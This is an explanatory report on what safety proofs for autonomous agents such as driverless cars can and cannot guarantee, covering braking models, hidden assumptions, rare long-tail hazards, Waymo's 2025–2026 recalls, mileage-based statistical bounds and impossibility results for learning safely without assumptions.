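# Robustness guarantees for autonomous agents facing unbounded unknown scenarios

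## What a safety guarantee for an autonomous agent states

A safety guarantee for an autonomous agent is a proven statement that the agent will stay out of harmful states if stated assumptions about it and its surroundings hold. An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions based on what it senses or reads, such as a driverless car, a delivery drone or a software agent that operates a computer. Most methods for proving such statements come from control theory, the engineering of how to steer physical systems, and from its overlap with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions work best.

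Engineers want proofs because autonomous agents work in places where nobody can list everything that might happen. Unlike a test, which shows how the agent behaved in one situation, a proof can cover infinitely many situations, such as every road with at least a given grip. But it covers only the situations that its assumptions describe.

### The parts, in a car that has to brake

Every guarantee starts from a model of how the agent and its surroundings change from one moment to the next. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a survey of methods for robots that learn, write it as

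x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

The index k counts time steps. The state x holds the quantities that describe the situation, u is the action, and f, the dynamics, gives the next state. The disturbance w covers everything else that affects the next state, such as a gust of wind, a slippery patch, or an error in the model. The rule that picks u from x is the policy, or controller. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation and describes w either by a probability distribution or by a bounded set of possible values, called the disturbance set.

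Take a car driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its state is the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v. Its action is how hard it asks the brakes to work, and the disturbance is the grip of the road, which caps the deceleration the car can get. If the car decelerates at b for a step of T seconds, then until it stops

v becomes v − bT, and d becomes d − vT + ½bT²

The failure set, the states the car must never enter, is d < 0. Suppose the policy commands 7 m/s² of braking, and the disturbance set contains every road that permits at least that much. The claim is then that the car never hits the obstacle if it starts braking at least v²/(2 × 7) metres away, which is 28.6 m at 20 m/s.

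The proof uses the margin m = d − v²/14. Substituting the new v and d into m, with b = 7, makes every term containing T cancel, so m stays the same from step to step. If m starts at zero or above, it therefore stays there, and because d = m + v²/14 and v²/14 is never negative, d is never negative either.

The proof relies on a safe set, which contains the states from which some policy can avoid failure forever, whatever the disturbance does within its own set. It needs this because, as Schoellig and colleagues point out, meeting a constraint at one instant does not guarantee meeting it at the next. A car 10 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s has not hit anything yet, but no policy can prevent the collision. Algebra is enough to find the safe set for this car. For more complicated systems, a computer has to calculate it, using methods such as Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.

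The example leaves out reaction time. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) analyses a similar rule from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a framework that Mobileye and its owner Intel were then running in a test fleet. Under this rule, the car may still be accelerating for a response time ρ before it brakes. With the values from one of the paper's examples, a response time of half a second and an acceleration of 0.3 g, the 28.6 m for a stationary obstacle grows to about 43 m.

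Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the original rule's claim, which compared only where two cars end up after both have braked. A following car with much better brakes can satisfy that comparison even if, in the calculation, it passes through the car in front and then stops behind it. They added a condition that the cars stay apart throughout the braking.

The failure set needs the same care, because a guarantee covers only the failures included in it. Koopman and Widen (2024) note in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work. Often the car had immobilised itself to avoid a crash. A guarantee that covers only collisions would still hold when a stationary robotaxi blocks a fire engine.

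### A valid proof with a false premise

Now put the same car on worse roads.

| Deceleration the road permits | Kind of surface | Stopping distance from 20 m/s | Speed left after 28.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s² | dry asphalt | 28.6 m | 0 |
| 4 m/s² | snow or wet leaves | 50 m | 13.1 m/s |
| 1 m/s² | ice | 200 m | 18.5 m/s |

On ice the car reaches the obstacle at nearly its full speed. The proof is still valid, but its premise that the road permits at least 7 m/s² of deceleration is false on ice.

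Even ordinary rain is enough to take the car outside its guarantee, though on wet asphalt it would overshoot by only about 3 m. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) uses measured friction coefficients of 0.8 for dry asphalt, 0.64 for wet asphalt, 0.41 for snow or wet leaves and 0.14 for glaze or aquaplaning. Multiplying these by gravity, 9.8 m/s², gives maximum braking decelerations of about 7.8, 6.3, 4.0 and 1.4 m/s².

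Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, put the general form into a single implication. In words:

(the property holds in the model) and (the assumptions hold for this deployment) ⇒ (the property holds in the real world)

The first bracket can be settled mathematically, but the second is a factual claim about a particular car on a particular road, and someone has to check it. Li and colleagues therefore count a statement as an assumption only if it could turn out to be false. They accept "The road permits at least 7 m/s²" but removed statements like "The environment behaves reasonably" from their data.

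*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), which introduced RSS, argues that a guarantee for driving in traffic cannot drop the condition. It calls the promise that a self-driving car will never be in an accident "Utopia", because other drivers can always cause a crash on a highway with several lanes, and a car that had to rule this out would never leave the parking lot. RSS therefore assumes "reasonable" worst cases for what other road users do. A working group of the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, has since addressed what counts as reasonable. Its 2022 standard, IEEE 2846, gives a minimum set of assumptions about other road users' foreseeable behaviour that developers of safety models have to consider.

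### How strong the claim is

Guarantees also differ in what they ensure when their assumptions hold. Brunke and colleagues distinguish three safety levels. They express each safety requirement j as a function c_j that is zero or negative when the agent meets the requirement. For the car, one function is enough, c = −d.

**Safety Level III** is the hard constraint: the agent meets every requirement at every step up to the horizon N.

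c_j(x(k), u(k), w(k)) ≤ 0 for all k from 0 to N and all j

The braking proof is of this kind.

**Safety Level II** asks for each requirement with a probability of at least p_j.

Pr[ c_j(x(k), u(k), w(k)) ≤ 0 ] ≥ p_j

When p_j = 1, this becomes the hard constraint again. The formula applies to each step separately. For example, a car braking from 20 m/s at 7 m/s² takes about 29 steps of a tenth of a second to stop. If it met its requirement with probability 0.99 at each step, and the steps were independent, it would complete the whole manoeuvre without a violation only about 75% of the time. A guarantee of 99% should therefore specify whether it applies per step, per trip or per year.

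**Safety Level I** only encourages the agent to comply. One version lets it exceed the limit by some amount ε_j, so that c_j ≤ ε_j, and adds a penalty to its objective that is zero only when every ε_j is zero. The other bounds the expected total over a run of N steps:

E[ Σ c_j(x(k), u(k), w(k)) ] ≤ d_j

where d_j is a budget (and has nothing to do with the distance d). If c_j is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, a budget of 0.001 permits one crash per thousand runs on average. The designer also has to keep c_j from going negative here, or a comfortable margin early in the run will pay for a violation at the end.

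The levels grade a guarantee's conclusion, not its premise, so they don't rank how safe the agent is in use. Suppose that 99 roads in 100 allow braking at 7 m/s². An engineer can then offer the 28.6 m rule as a Level III guarantee that assumes good grip, or as a Level II guarantee with p = 0.99 over that population of roads. The car is the same in both cases and crashes on the same icy mornings. Koopman and colleagues object to the first version when the bound is only probably true, writing that choosing such a "worst" case "simply buries the problem". But the Level II version also has a hidden premise, that future roads will resemble the ones counted, which may not hold in winter.

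### Where learning comes in

For many robots, engineers cannot write f down exactly, so they learn part of it, or the policy, from data. Brunke and colleagues group these methods into three families according to where each one uses learning.

In the first family, the engineer starts from a model and uses data to learn the uncertain part of the dynamics. The car would begin with a cautious range for the grip and narrow it as it drives. The guarantee comes from control theory and is normally at Level II or III. The second family encourages safety within reinforcement learning, usually without a prior model, for example by penalising dangerous actions. This gives Level I. The third takes a learned controller, which may have been trained without regard to safety, and certifies it from outside by either restricting or overriding its actions. For the car, a supervisor could brake hard when the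 margin m reaches zero, whatever network was driving. The result is typically Level II or III, and like the first family, this one needs a model of the dynamics.

The methods have advanced a good deal since the survey, but those that require less prior knowledge still generally offer weaker guarantees. Schoellig and colleagues list what each kind of method requires and provides in their 2026 overview. Model-free reinforcement learning needs little more than a reward and a definition of states and actions, and they list its guarantees as "none intrinsic".

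The survey does not cover perception, state estimation, planning or systems of several agents, which limits how far its results apply to a car in traffic. Brunke and colleagues assume throughout that the controller has direct access to possibly noisy measurements of the state. In the braking example, this means the car is given the distance d. A real car has to estimate d from cameras and other sensors, and its estimate can be badly wrong. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi behind a long articulated bus that tracked the front half of the bus, ignored the back half and drove into it. No braking rule can prevent such a crash if it is given the distance to the front half of the bus instead of the back.

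The wider literature has much the same gap. Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance, and found 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Of the labels they gave to the assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling and 8.5% sensing or perception. These percentages are rough, because the labelling involved judgement and covered only assumptions that authors wrote down. As Li and colleagues suggest, the share for sensing is probably low because many authors assume accurate sensing without saying so, rather than because the guarantees depend little on it. They also found that many safety guarantees hold only from a declared set of starting states. In the braking proof, for example, a car that begins to brake at 25 m has no guarantee even on dry asphalt.

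### What can be unknown

"Uncertain grip" can mean quite different things, and a proof has to treat them differently.

The grip may be **a parameter with a known range**, meaning one fixed number for the whole road, between 1 and 8 m/s², whose exact value is initially unknown. Because the number is fixed, measurements from each braking help predict the next. Adaptive control uses these measurements to adjust the controller as they come in. The engineer must know the form of the equation that contains the parameter, and Brunke and colleagues caution that even then the estimate does not in general converge to the true value.

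The grip may also be **a disturbance with a known bound**, changing from metre to metre but never falling below, say, 4 m/s². Past readings then help little, because the next metre could be the worst one. Robust control uses a single controller that works for any grip within the bound, so the car has to leave 50 m to stop even on a dry stretch.

That caution quickly becomes impractical. Koopman and colleagues calculate following distances for two cars at 25 m/s where the one in front can brake at up to 1 g. If the follower can count on braking at 0.6 g or more, it needs 40.5 m. If it can count on only 0.05 g, as on ice, it needs 695 m. Drivers would not accept a car that kept the longer distance on dry roads. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operating domain, the conditions in which the car is meant to work, into small regions with tight bounds, and proving safety within each.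 All the uncertainty is then about whether the car has picked the right region. They acknowledge that this does not reduce the uncertainty, but it does make it easier to see.

Lastly, **an event may fall outside the model**. Koopman and colleagues list examples for RSS: a road that ices over suddenly, a spilled cargo of slime eels, brakes that fade from heat, and a boulder that drops in front of the leading car and stops it harder than any brakes could. Some of these only push a quantity past its bound. The braking model can represent grip of 0.5 m/s², so an engineer who thought of it could widen the disturbance set and accept a larger required distance. Others can't be represented in the model. For example, no value of w represents a truck sliding backwards down an icy hill towards the car, because the equation for d contains no term for the obstacle's motion. The engineer would have to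 anticipate this event and write a different f.

Koopman and Widen observe that established definitions limit a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe, to a given application in a given environment, and that a human operator traditionally judged whether the system was still in that environment. A pilot, for example, avoids storms. A driverless car has to recognise for itself when it has left the conditions its guarantee covers, and it needs a tolerable response when this happens at short notice, as in a cloudburst on a day forecast to be sunny.

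## Rare scenarios and what testing can show about them

Test driving finds the situations that a car can't handle if they come up often enough. But a rare kind of event may take hundreds of millions of miles to appear once, and there may be so many rare kinds that a fleet keeps encountering new ones for as long as it drives.

### The long tail

Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. A sample of a million Powerball tickets will probably include no jackpot winner, since each ticket's odds are about 1 in 292 million. A model trained on the payouts from that sample would then learn nothing about the jackpot, although it is the reason many people buy tickets.

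Koopman expects the hazards of open roads to follow a heavy-tailed, or long-tailed, distribution. He means that there are huge numbers of event types, each unlikely enough to be missing from the training data, and that their combined risk is too large to ignore.

Two imaginary road networks show what difference this makes. One has 10 types of hazard and the other has 100,000, but the total rate of hazardous events is the same. A fleet drives a million miles on each, and its engineers fix every type that occurs. The chance that a type with rate q per mile does not occur in M miles is e^(−qM), so K types with the same rate leave an expected residual rate of

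K × q × e^(−qM)

| | Few common hazards | Many rare hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Number of types, K | 10 | 100,000 |
| Rate of each type per mile, q | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Total rate per mile | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Events expected in a million miles | 100 | 100 |
| Types expected to occur at least once | 10 | about 100 |
| Rate per mile after the fixes | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ | about 10⁻⁴ |

The engineers see about 100 hazardous events on each network. On the first network, their fixes leave one hazardous event every 220 million miles. On the second network, there is still one about every 10,000 miles, because they have fixed 100 of the 100,000 types of event. Halving that rate would take 693 million miles of driving and fixing.

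Ordinary objects are enough to produce so many types. Koopman has seen stop signs at naval air stations that require drivers to yield to jet fighters, but most of his examples combine ordinary things. Suppose a car meets a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross, then drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding a portable sign, the car has to wait until the worker turns it to "slow". Any good training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but may not contain this combination. Thirty features that can each be present or absent allow more than a billion combinations, though most will call for no special behaviour.

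The calculation for the two networks assumes that each fix removes only one type, which is too pessimistic for software that generalises. If each of the 100 fixes also removed 99 similar types, the engineers could remove up to 10,000 types and cut the rate by up to a tenth. With 999 similar types per fix, they could in principle remove them all. How much the fixes cut the rate therefore depends a good deal on how well driving software generalises from one situation to another.

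Koopman argues that machine learning lacks the common sense that helps people cope with unfamiliar situations. He thinks that catching enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. This is one engineer's judgement, from an essay that he says aims for intuition rather than mathematical rigour.

A fleet's own log gives some indication of which network it is driving on. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published an estimate that he credited to Alan Turing. The probability that the next event will be of a type not yet seen is about

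N₁ / N

where N is the number of events so far and N₁ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once. Suppose that a fleet logs 20 hazardous events in 200,000 miles. Seven involve debris, five involve cyclists running red lights, four involve double-parked lorries, and the other four are each the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate is 4/20, so about one event in five will be of a new type.

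The estimate works because the expected number of types seen exactly once in M miles is M times the expected rate of the types not yet seen. If type i has rate qᵢ, that number is the sum of qᵢM e^(−qᵢM). Dividing N₁ by the mileage therefore estimates the unseen rate, which here is 4/200,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁵ per mile. On the network with few hazards, each type would occur about ten times in a million miles, and the estimated share of the event rate from unseen types would be close to zero. On the other network, nearly all of the 100 events would be the only one of their type, and the estimated share would be close to one.

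The estimate assumes that future events come from the same mix as past ones. It also depends on how finely the engineers sort events into types. If they treat every wet junction as its own type, there will always be many types seen only once. The estimate also covers only how often new events will occur, not how bad they will be.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the root difficulty is that safety-critical events are rare and driving involves a vast number of variables, such as weather, road layout and the behaviour of other people. They call this combination the curse of rarity. They complain that people use the phrase "long-tail challenge" without defining it, and say that whether the distribution has a long tail "is not essential".

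Their argument concerns how a neural network learns. Training adjusts the network's parameters along a gradient, the direction that most improves its performance, which the training software estimates by averaging over a batch of examples. If only a few examples are safety-critical, the ordinary ones may add little except noise. To measure this, Liu and Feng define the rarity r as −log₁₀ of the probability that an example is critical, so that one critical example in a million gives r = 6. They then prove that

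variance using all examples ≥ 10^r × variance using only the critical ones

The proof assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average and that the squared gradient is unrelated to whether an example is critical. Liu and Feng consider the second assumption roughly true early in training, when the parameters are still close to random, and they don't think either assumption has to hold exactly in practice.

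At r = 6, the ordinary examples multiply the variance by at least a million. Liu and Feng describe the growth as exponential because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale. The factor 10^r is one divided by the probability of a critical example, so halving that probability doubles the factor.

The problem gets worse as cars become safer, because they produce fewer critical events to learn from. Liu and Feng also note that methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios of common to rare classes of up to about 1,000 to 1, but ratios in safety-critical perception often exceed a million to 1. Discarding the ordinary examples would reduce the noise, but engineers would still have to find the rare ones and decide which examples count as critical.

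Proofs have the same problem, because they assume that the disturbance set covers every rare event, and rarity makes this assumption hard to check. In the braking example, a million measurements on dry asphalt provide almost no evidence about the lowest grip the car will ever encounter.

The two imaginary networks help show how Liu and Feng differ from Koopman. Both networks start with one hazardous event per 10,000 miles, so a theorem that depends only on rarity gives the same result for both. Yet after a million miles and a round of fixes, one is about 22,000 times as dangerous as the other, entirely because they differ in the number of types of hazardous event. A network whose only hazard occurs once in a billion miles has no long tail, but its engineers would still struggle to observe that hazard or learn from it.

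Hazardous events are therefore hard to learn from and to measure because they are rare, and fixing the ones that turn up may barely reduce the risk because of the shape of the distribution. The disagreement is also smaller than it sounds, because the many variables that Liu and Feng emphasise make Koopman's many combinations possible.

### Waymo's recalls in 2026

The recalls by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, give reason to doubt the assumption made so far that every fix works perfectly.

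On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed. Waymo described the event to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places the event in San Antonio, Texas, during severe weather.

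The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from high-speed roads that might flood, but didn't change how the driving software responded to water. In terms of the braking example, Waymo narrowed the operating domain so that the faulty behaviour was less likely to matter.

A second recall, of 3,871 vehicles, concerned closed construction zones on freeways. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures to improve how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo attributed these events to software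 that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the problem came back, with eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In some, cars entered construction zones in Burlingame, California, and in another, a car tried to get around a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic (Engadget, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). California barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide.

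The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reported that Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. According to Rivers, each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, but it did not yet have a final remedy.

The other November recall followed a crash on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), the car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Any controller that tracks only what its sensors currently detect could fail this way, because an order to wait still applies when the officer is out of sight.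 Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

Waymo's trouble with school buses has lasted longest. US law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop, but some then drove on before the bus had finished its stop. Waymo's explanation, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025), is that its engineers had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car was waiting, the software could determine that it was in the bus's way and should move. The failure occurred because two sensible rules, stopping for a school bus and staying out of its way, conflicted.

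Waymo updated the software by 17 November 2025 and filed a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20 violations by 1 December. The district's count reached 24 by mid-January, including one around 12 January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

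In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo declared the fix complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The later changes may therefore have worked, although a lack of citations is weaker evidence than a test of the behaviour.

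Floods, traffic cones, police officers and school buses are all familiar to human drivers, and in three of the four cases the car detected the hazard or began to respond correctly before doing the wrong thing. Koopman speculates that end-to-end learning, in which one network learns to turn sensor data into driving, makes bad behaviour harder to correct because engineers have to guess which additional data will change it.

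If each fix removes only 80% of a hazard's rate, the first imaginary network's residual rate after a million miles is about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per mile instead of 4.5 × 10⁻⁹, more than 4,000 times as high. The second network's residual rate hardly changes, since most of its hazards have never occurred.

### How many miles are enough

Engineers can also bound the total risk without listing the hazards. If a car has probability p of a fatal failure in each mile, and miles are independent, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, the fleet has to drive far enough that a rate of p would have produced a failure-free run only 5% of the time:

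e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = ln(1/0.05)/p ≈ 3/p

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this calculation to the 2013 US rate of about 1.09 driving deaths per 100 million miles. With p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, n is 275 million miles. A fleet that drives this far without a death has shown, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. One death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. The same formula gives the distance needed to find a hazard. A fleet must drive about three billion miles to have a 95% chance of encountering a type of hazard that occurs once in a billion miles.

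Liu and Feng call such testing impractical because it requires distances like these. But the bound covers even hazards that nobody has thought of, because it counts deaths whatever their cause. If many kinds of rare events together killed people often, those deaths would show up in the total.

The formula assumes that miles are independent and that future miles resemble past ones. Waymo's closures show how the first assumption can fail. Seven of its cars made the same kind of mistake in one region on one day, and a citywide power cut could also put many cars in the same unfamiliar situation. Ten million miles driven on similar days therefore provide less evidence than the formula implies.

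### What happens when the software changes

The bound applies only to the version of the car that drove the miles. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, but over 25 software releases, each used for 11 million miles. The latest release's own miles only establish that its death rate is below 3 per 11 million miles, a limit 25 times the human rate. Counting all 275 million miles toward the latest release assumes that no release was worse than the ones before it.

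That can be false. The school-bus recall covered software from the release of 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November. If the August release introduced the fault, as the range of the recall suggests, driving with earlier software could not have revealed it. But a company has to change its software to fix faults, so it needs some way to apply evidence from earlier releases to later ones.

Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from research on software reliability, requires less prior information than ordinary Bayesian inference, which starts from a full probability distribution over the possible failure rates. Few people can justify such a distribution. With the conservative method, an assessor might state only that, based on the design and earlier tests, there is a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below some very low value ε. The method then finds, among all distributions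 consistent with that statement, the one that gives the least favourable result.

Here, that distribution puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above the target rate p. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the true rate is no higher than p is at least

θe^(−nε) / (θe^(−nε) + (1 − θ)e^(−np))

An assessor who is 90% sure before testing that the car's fatality rate is a tenth of the human rate needs about 76 million failure-free miles to reach 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts out 50% sure needs about 300 million miles, and one who starts out 10% sure needs about 524 million. A strong prior judgement can therefore greatly reduce the driving required, but the argument then depends mostly on the evidence for that judgement. That evidence must be separate from the test miles, or the assessor counts the same evidence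 twice.

For a new release, the assessor must also judge how likely it is to be at least as safe as the old one. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that the old release meets the target and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. Then the confidence that the new one meets the target is at least 0.95 + 0.90 − 1, or 85%, however the two judgements are related. The update therefore lowers confidence by at most 10 percentage points, but the school-bus case suggests that 90% may be too high for an update that changes how rules interact.

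### Simulating rare events

Simulation can produce many more miles than a fleet can, but nearly all of them are uneventful if conditions are sampled at their natural frequency. Suppose the car travelling at 20 m/s that starts braking 28.6 m from an obstacle always crashes on ice and never crashes otherwise. If one such stop in 10,000 happens on ice, an engineer using this sampling needs about a million simulated stops to estimate the crash probability with a relative standard error of 10%.

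Importance sampling simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur and corrects for this by weighting the results. The engineer puts ice in half of the simulated stops instead of one in 10,000, and gives each icy stop a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If the vehicle crashes on every icy stop and no others, 1,000 stops will produce about 500 crashes, which gives an estimate close to the true probability of 500 × 0.0002/1,000, or 0.0001. A relative standard error of 10% now takes about 100 stops.

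In general, if P is the natural distribution of scenarios and Q the one that the engineer draws from, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ 1[scenario i ends in failure] × P(scenario i)/Q(scenario i)

This is correct on average only if Q gives some chance to every scenario that can occur and lead to failure. The engineer also has to know P. If ice is three times as common as the weights imply, the estimate will be a third of the true risk, however many simulations are run. The simulator matters too. If it models braking wrongly, the estimate may be precise but will describe a car that brakes differently from the real one. If it contains no floods, the estimate will leave out the risk from flooding.

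The curse of rarity returns in scenarios with many vehicles and decisions. The weight of a whole scenario is the product of the weights of its steps, so small mismatches compound. If each of 100 independent steps raises the mean squared weight by 10%, together they raise it by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000, and a few runs can dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng report severe inefficiency of this kind, and note that many existing methods therefore handle only short scenarios with few moving objects.

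Their remedy, dense deep reinforcement learning, trains simulated drivers to create dangerous situations and learns only from the safety-critical moments. They report that it greatly reduces the variance of the gradient estimates. This speeds up the search for failures, but the result still depends on the accuracy of the simulated road users.

### What Waymo's mileage settles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. On its safety data hub, Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. It adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The counts below follow from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

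| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | −95% |

The mileage is large enough to draw conclusions about these outcomes. Even with only three events, the upper end of the 95% Poisson interval is about 0.03 per million miles, compared with a human rate of 0.21. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

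Bias could still account for part of the difference. Human drivers don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure for crashes with any injury, using a national estimate of unreported injury crashes. It doesn't adjust the figures for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything makes those comparisons less favourable to its cars. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it doesn't show how the cars compare with sober, attentive ones.

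The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an outside research body funded by US insurers, found a similar reduction in injuries when it studied about 50 million driverless miles in four cities. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives an 81% lower rate of crashes with injuries and a 68% lower rate of crashes that a person would normally report to the police. The second figure ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

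Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes alone, so it doesn't report them separately. The simple rule requires 275 million miles with no deaths. Waymo's total is still slightly short of that, and there has been at least one death. According to the Arizona Daily Star's *Data* (2026), a news report on Waymo's crash figures, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him.

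If that was the only death in the 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound is about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, above the national human rate of 1.09. The observed rate would be well below the human one, but there is not yet enough data to rule out that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. The national rate is also only a rough comparison, because it includes freeways and rural roads. A proper comparison would need the human rate for the streets where Waymo drives.

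The results behind the averages also differ by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions than expected at the human rate, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. They had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, compared with an expected 13, but this difference is not significant.

All of this is consistent with the recalls. The crash count doesn't include cases where a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone or drives through a construction zone without damage. The comparison also covers only surface streets, whereas the closed-lane recalls concern freeways. It pools software releases because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for each.

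The record therefore supports a strong claim about injuries on the streets where Waymo has been driving, with roughly the mix of software it has used. Applying the claim to a new city or software release requires a further argument that the differences don't matter. The record also lacks some driving conditions. Waymo notes that the cities in its comparison get no appreciable snow, so its 271 million miles contain very little evidence about how its cars would brake on ice.

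## What cannot be guaranteed without assumptions

No agent can stay safe in every possible environment, as a short argument shows. Engineers would like such an agent because nobody can list or test every scenario.

Suppose the car rounds a bend at 20 m/s on a snow-covered road and finds a stationary obstacle 35 m ahead. It can brake in its lane or steer onto the verge. In one possible world, the snow on the road hides ice and the verge is firm, so braking is fatal and steering is safe. In the other, the car can brake at 7 m/s² on the road, but the snow on the verge hides a ditch, so braking is safe and steering is fatal. Everything the car has sensed so far is the same in both worlds.

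Because the policy receives the same data in both worlds, it brakes with the same probability p in both. It fails with probability p in the icy world and 1 − p in the world with the ditch. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is ½ or more. More training data can't help if it is also the same in both worlds. With n actions and n worlds, each with a different safe action, the same reasoning gives a failure probability of at least 1 − 1/n in some world.

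*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) describes the Heaven or Hell problem, in which one of two actions brings unlimited reward, the other brings unlimited loss, and the agent can only guess which is which.

The problem is hopeless because the mistake is irreversible and the car learns nothing about which world it is in before it acts. If the wrong choice only dented a bumper, the car could try braking once and choose correctly on every later trip. If it had tested its brakes gently before the bend, it would have detected the ice. The argument also requires that no action be safe in both worlds, which depends on what the car did earlier. If it had been travelling at 8 m/s, it could have stopped within 32 m even on ice that limits braking to 1 m/s².

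But choosing 8 m/s requires knowing that no road permits less than 1 m/s², which is an assumption about the disturbance. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) calls safe exploration "almost impossible" with a completely unknown model, because the agent could discover unsafe moves only by making them. The paper instead assumes an uncertain model, which gives a set of possible next states for each state and action. If the model is well calibrated, meaning that the set always contains the true next state, then the true next state is safe whenever every state in the set is safe.

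Starting with a policy known to be safe also helps. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the learner may take an action only if the safety cost so far, plus a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the safe policy, stays below a budget. Otherwise the safe policy acts. If the model is well calibrated and some further conditions hold, this satisfies the safety constraint with probability 1 − δ in every episode, for a small δ. A learned controller for the car could then brake late only while the cautious starting controller could still take over in time.

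### An agent that tries everything

Much of reinforcement learning avoids the two-world problem by assuming ergodicity, which means the agent can reach any state from any other and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, worked out what happens without this assumption.

They consider every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate to any desired precision. The environment's behaviour may change over time, the agent may see only part of the state, and nothing resets it after a mistake. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The value V of a policy is its expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every one of these environments,

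V*(history so far) − V^π(history so far) → 0 with probability 1

where V* is the best value achievable from that point on. Weak asymptotic optimality only asks that the average of this gap goes to zero.

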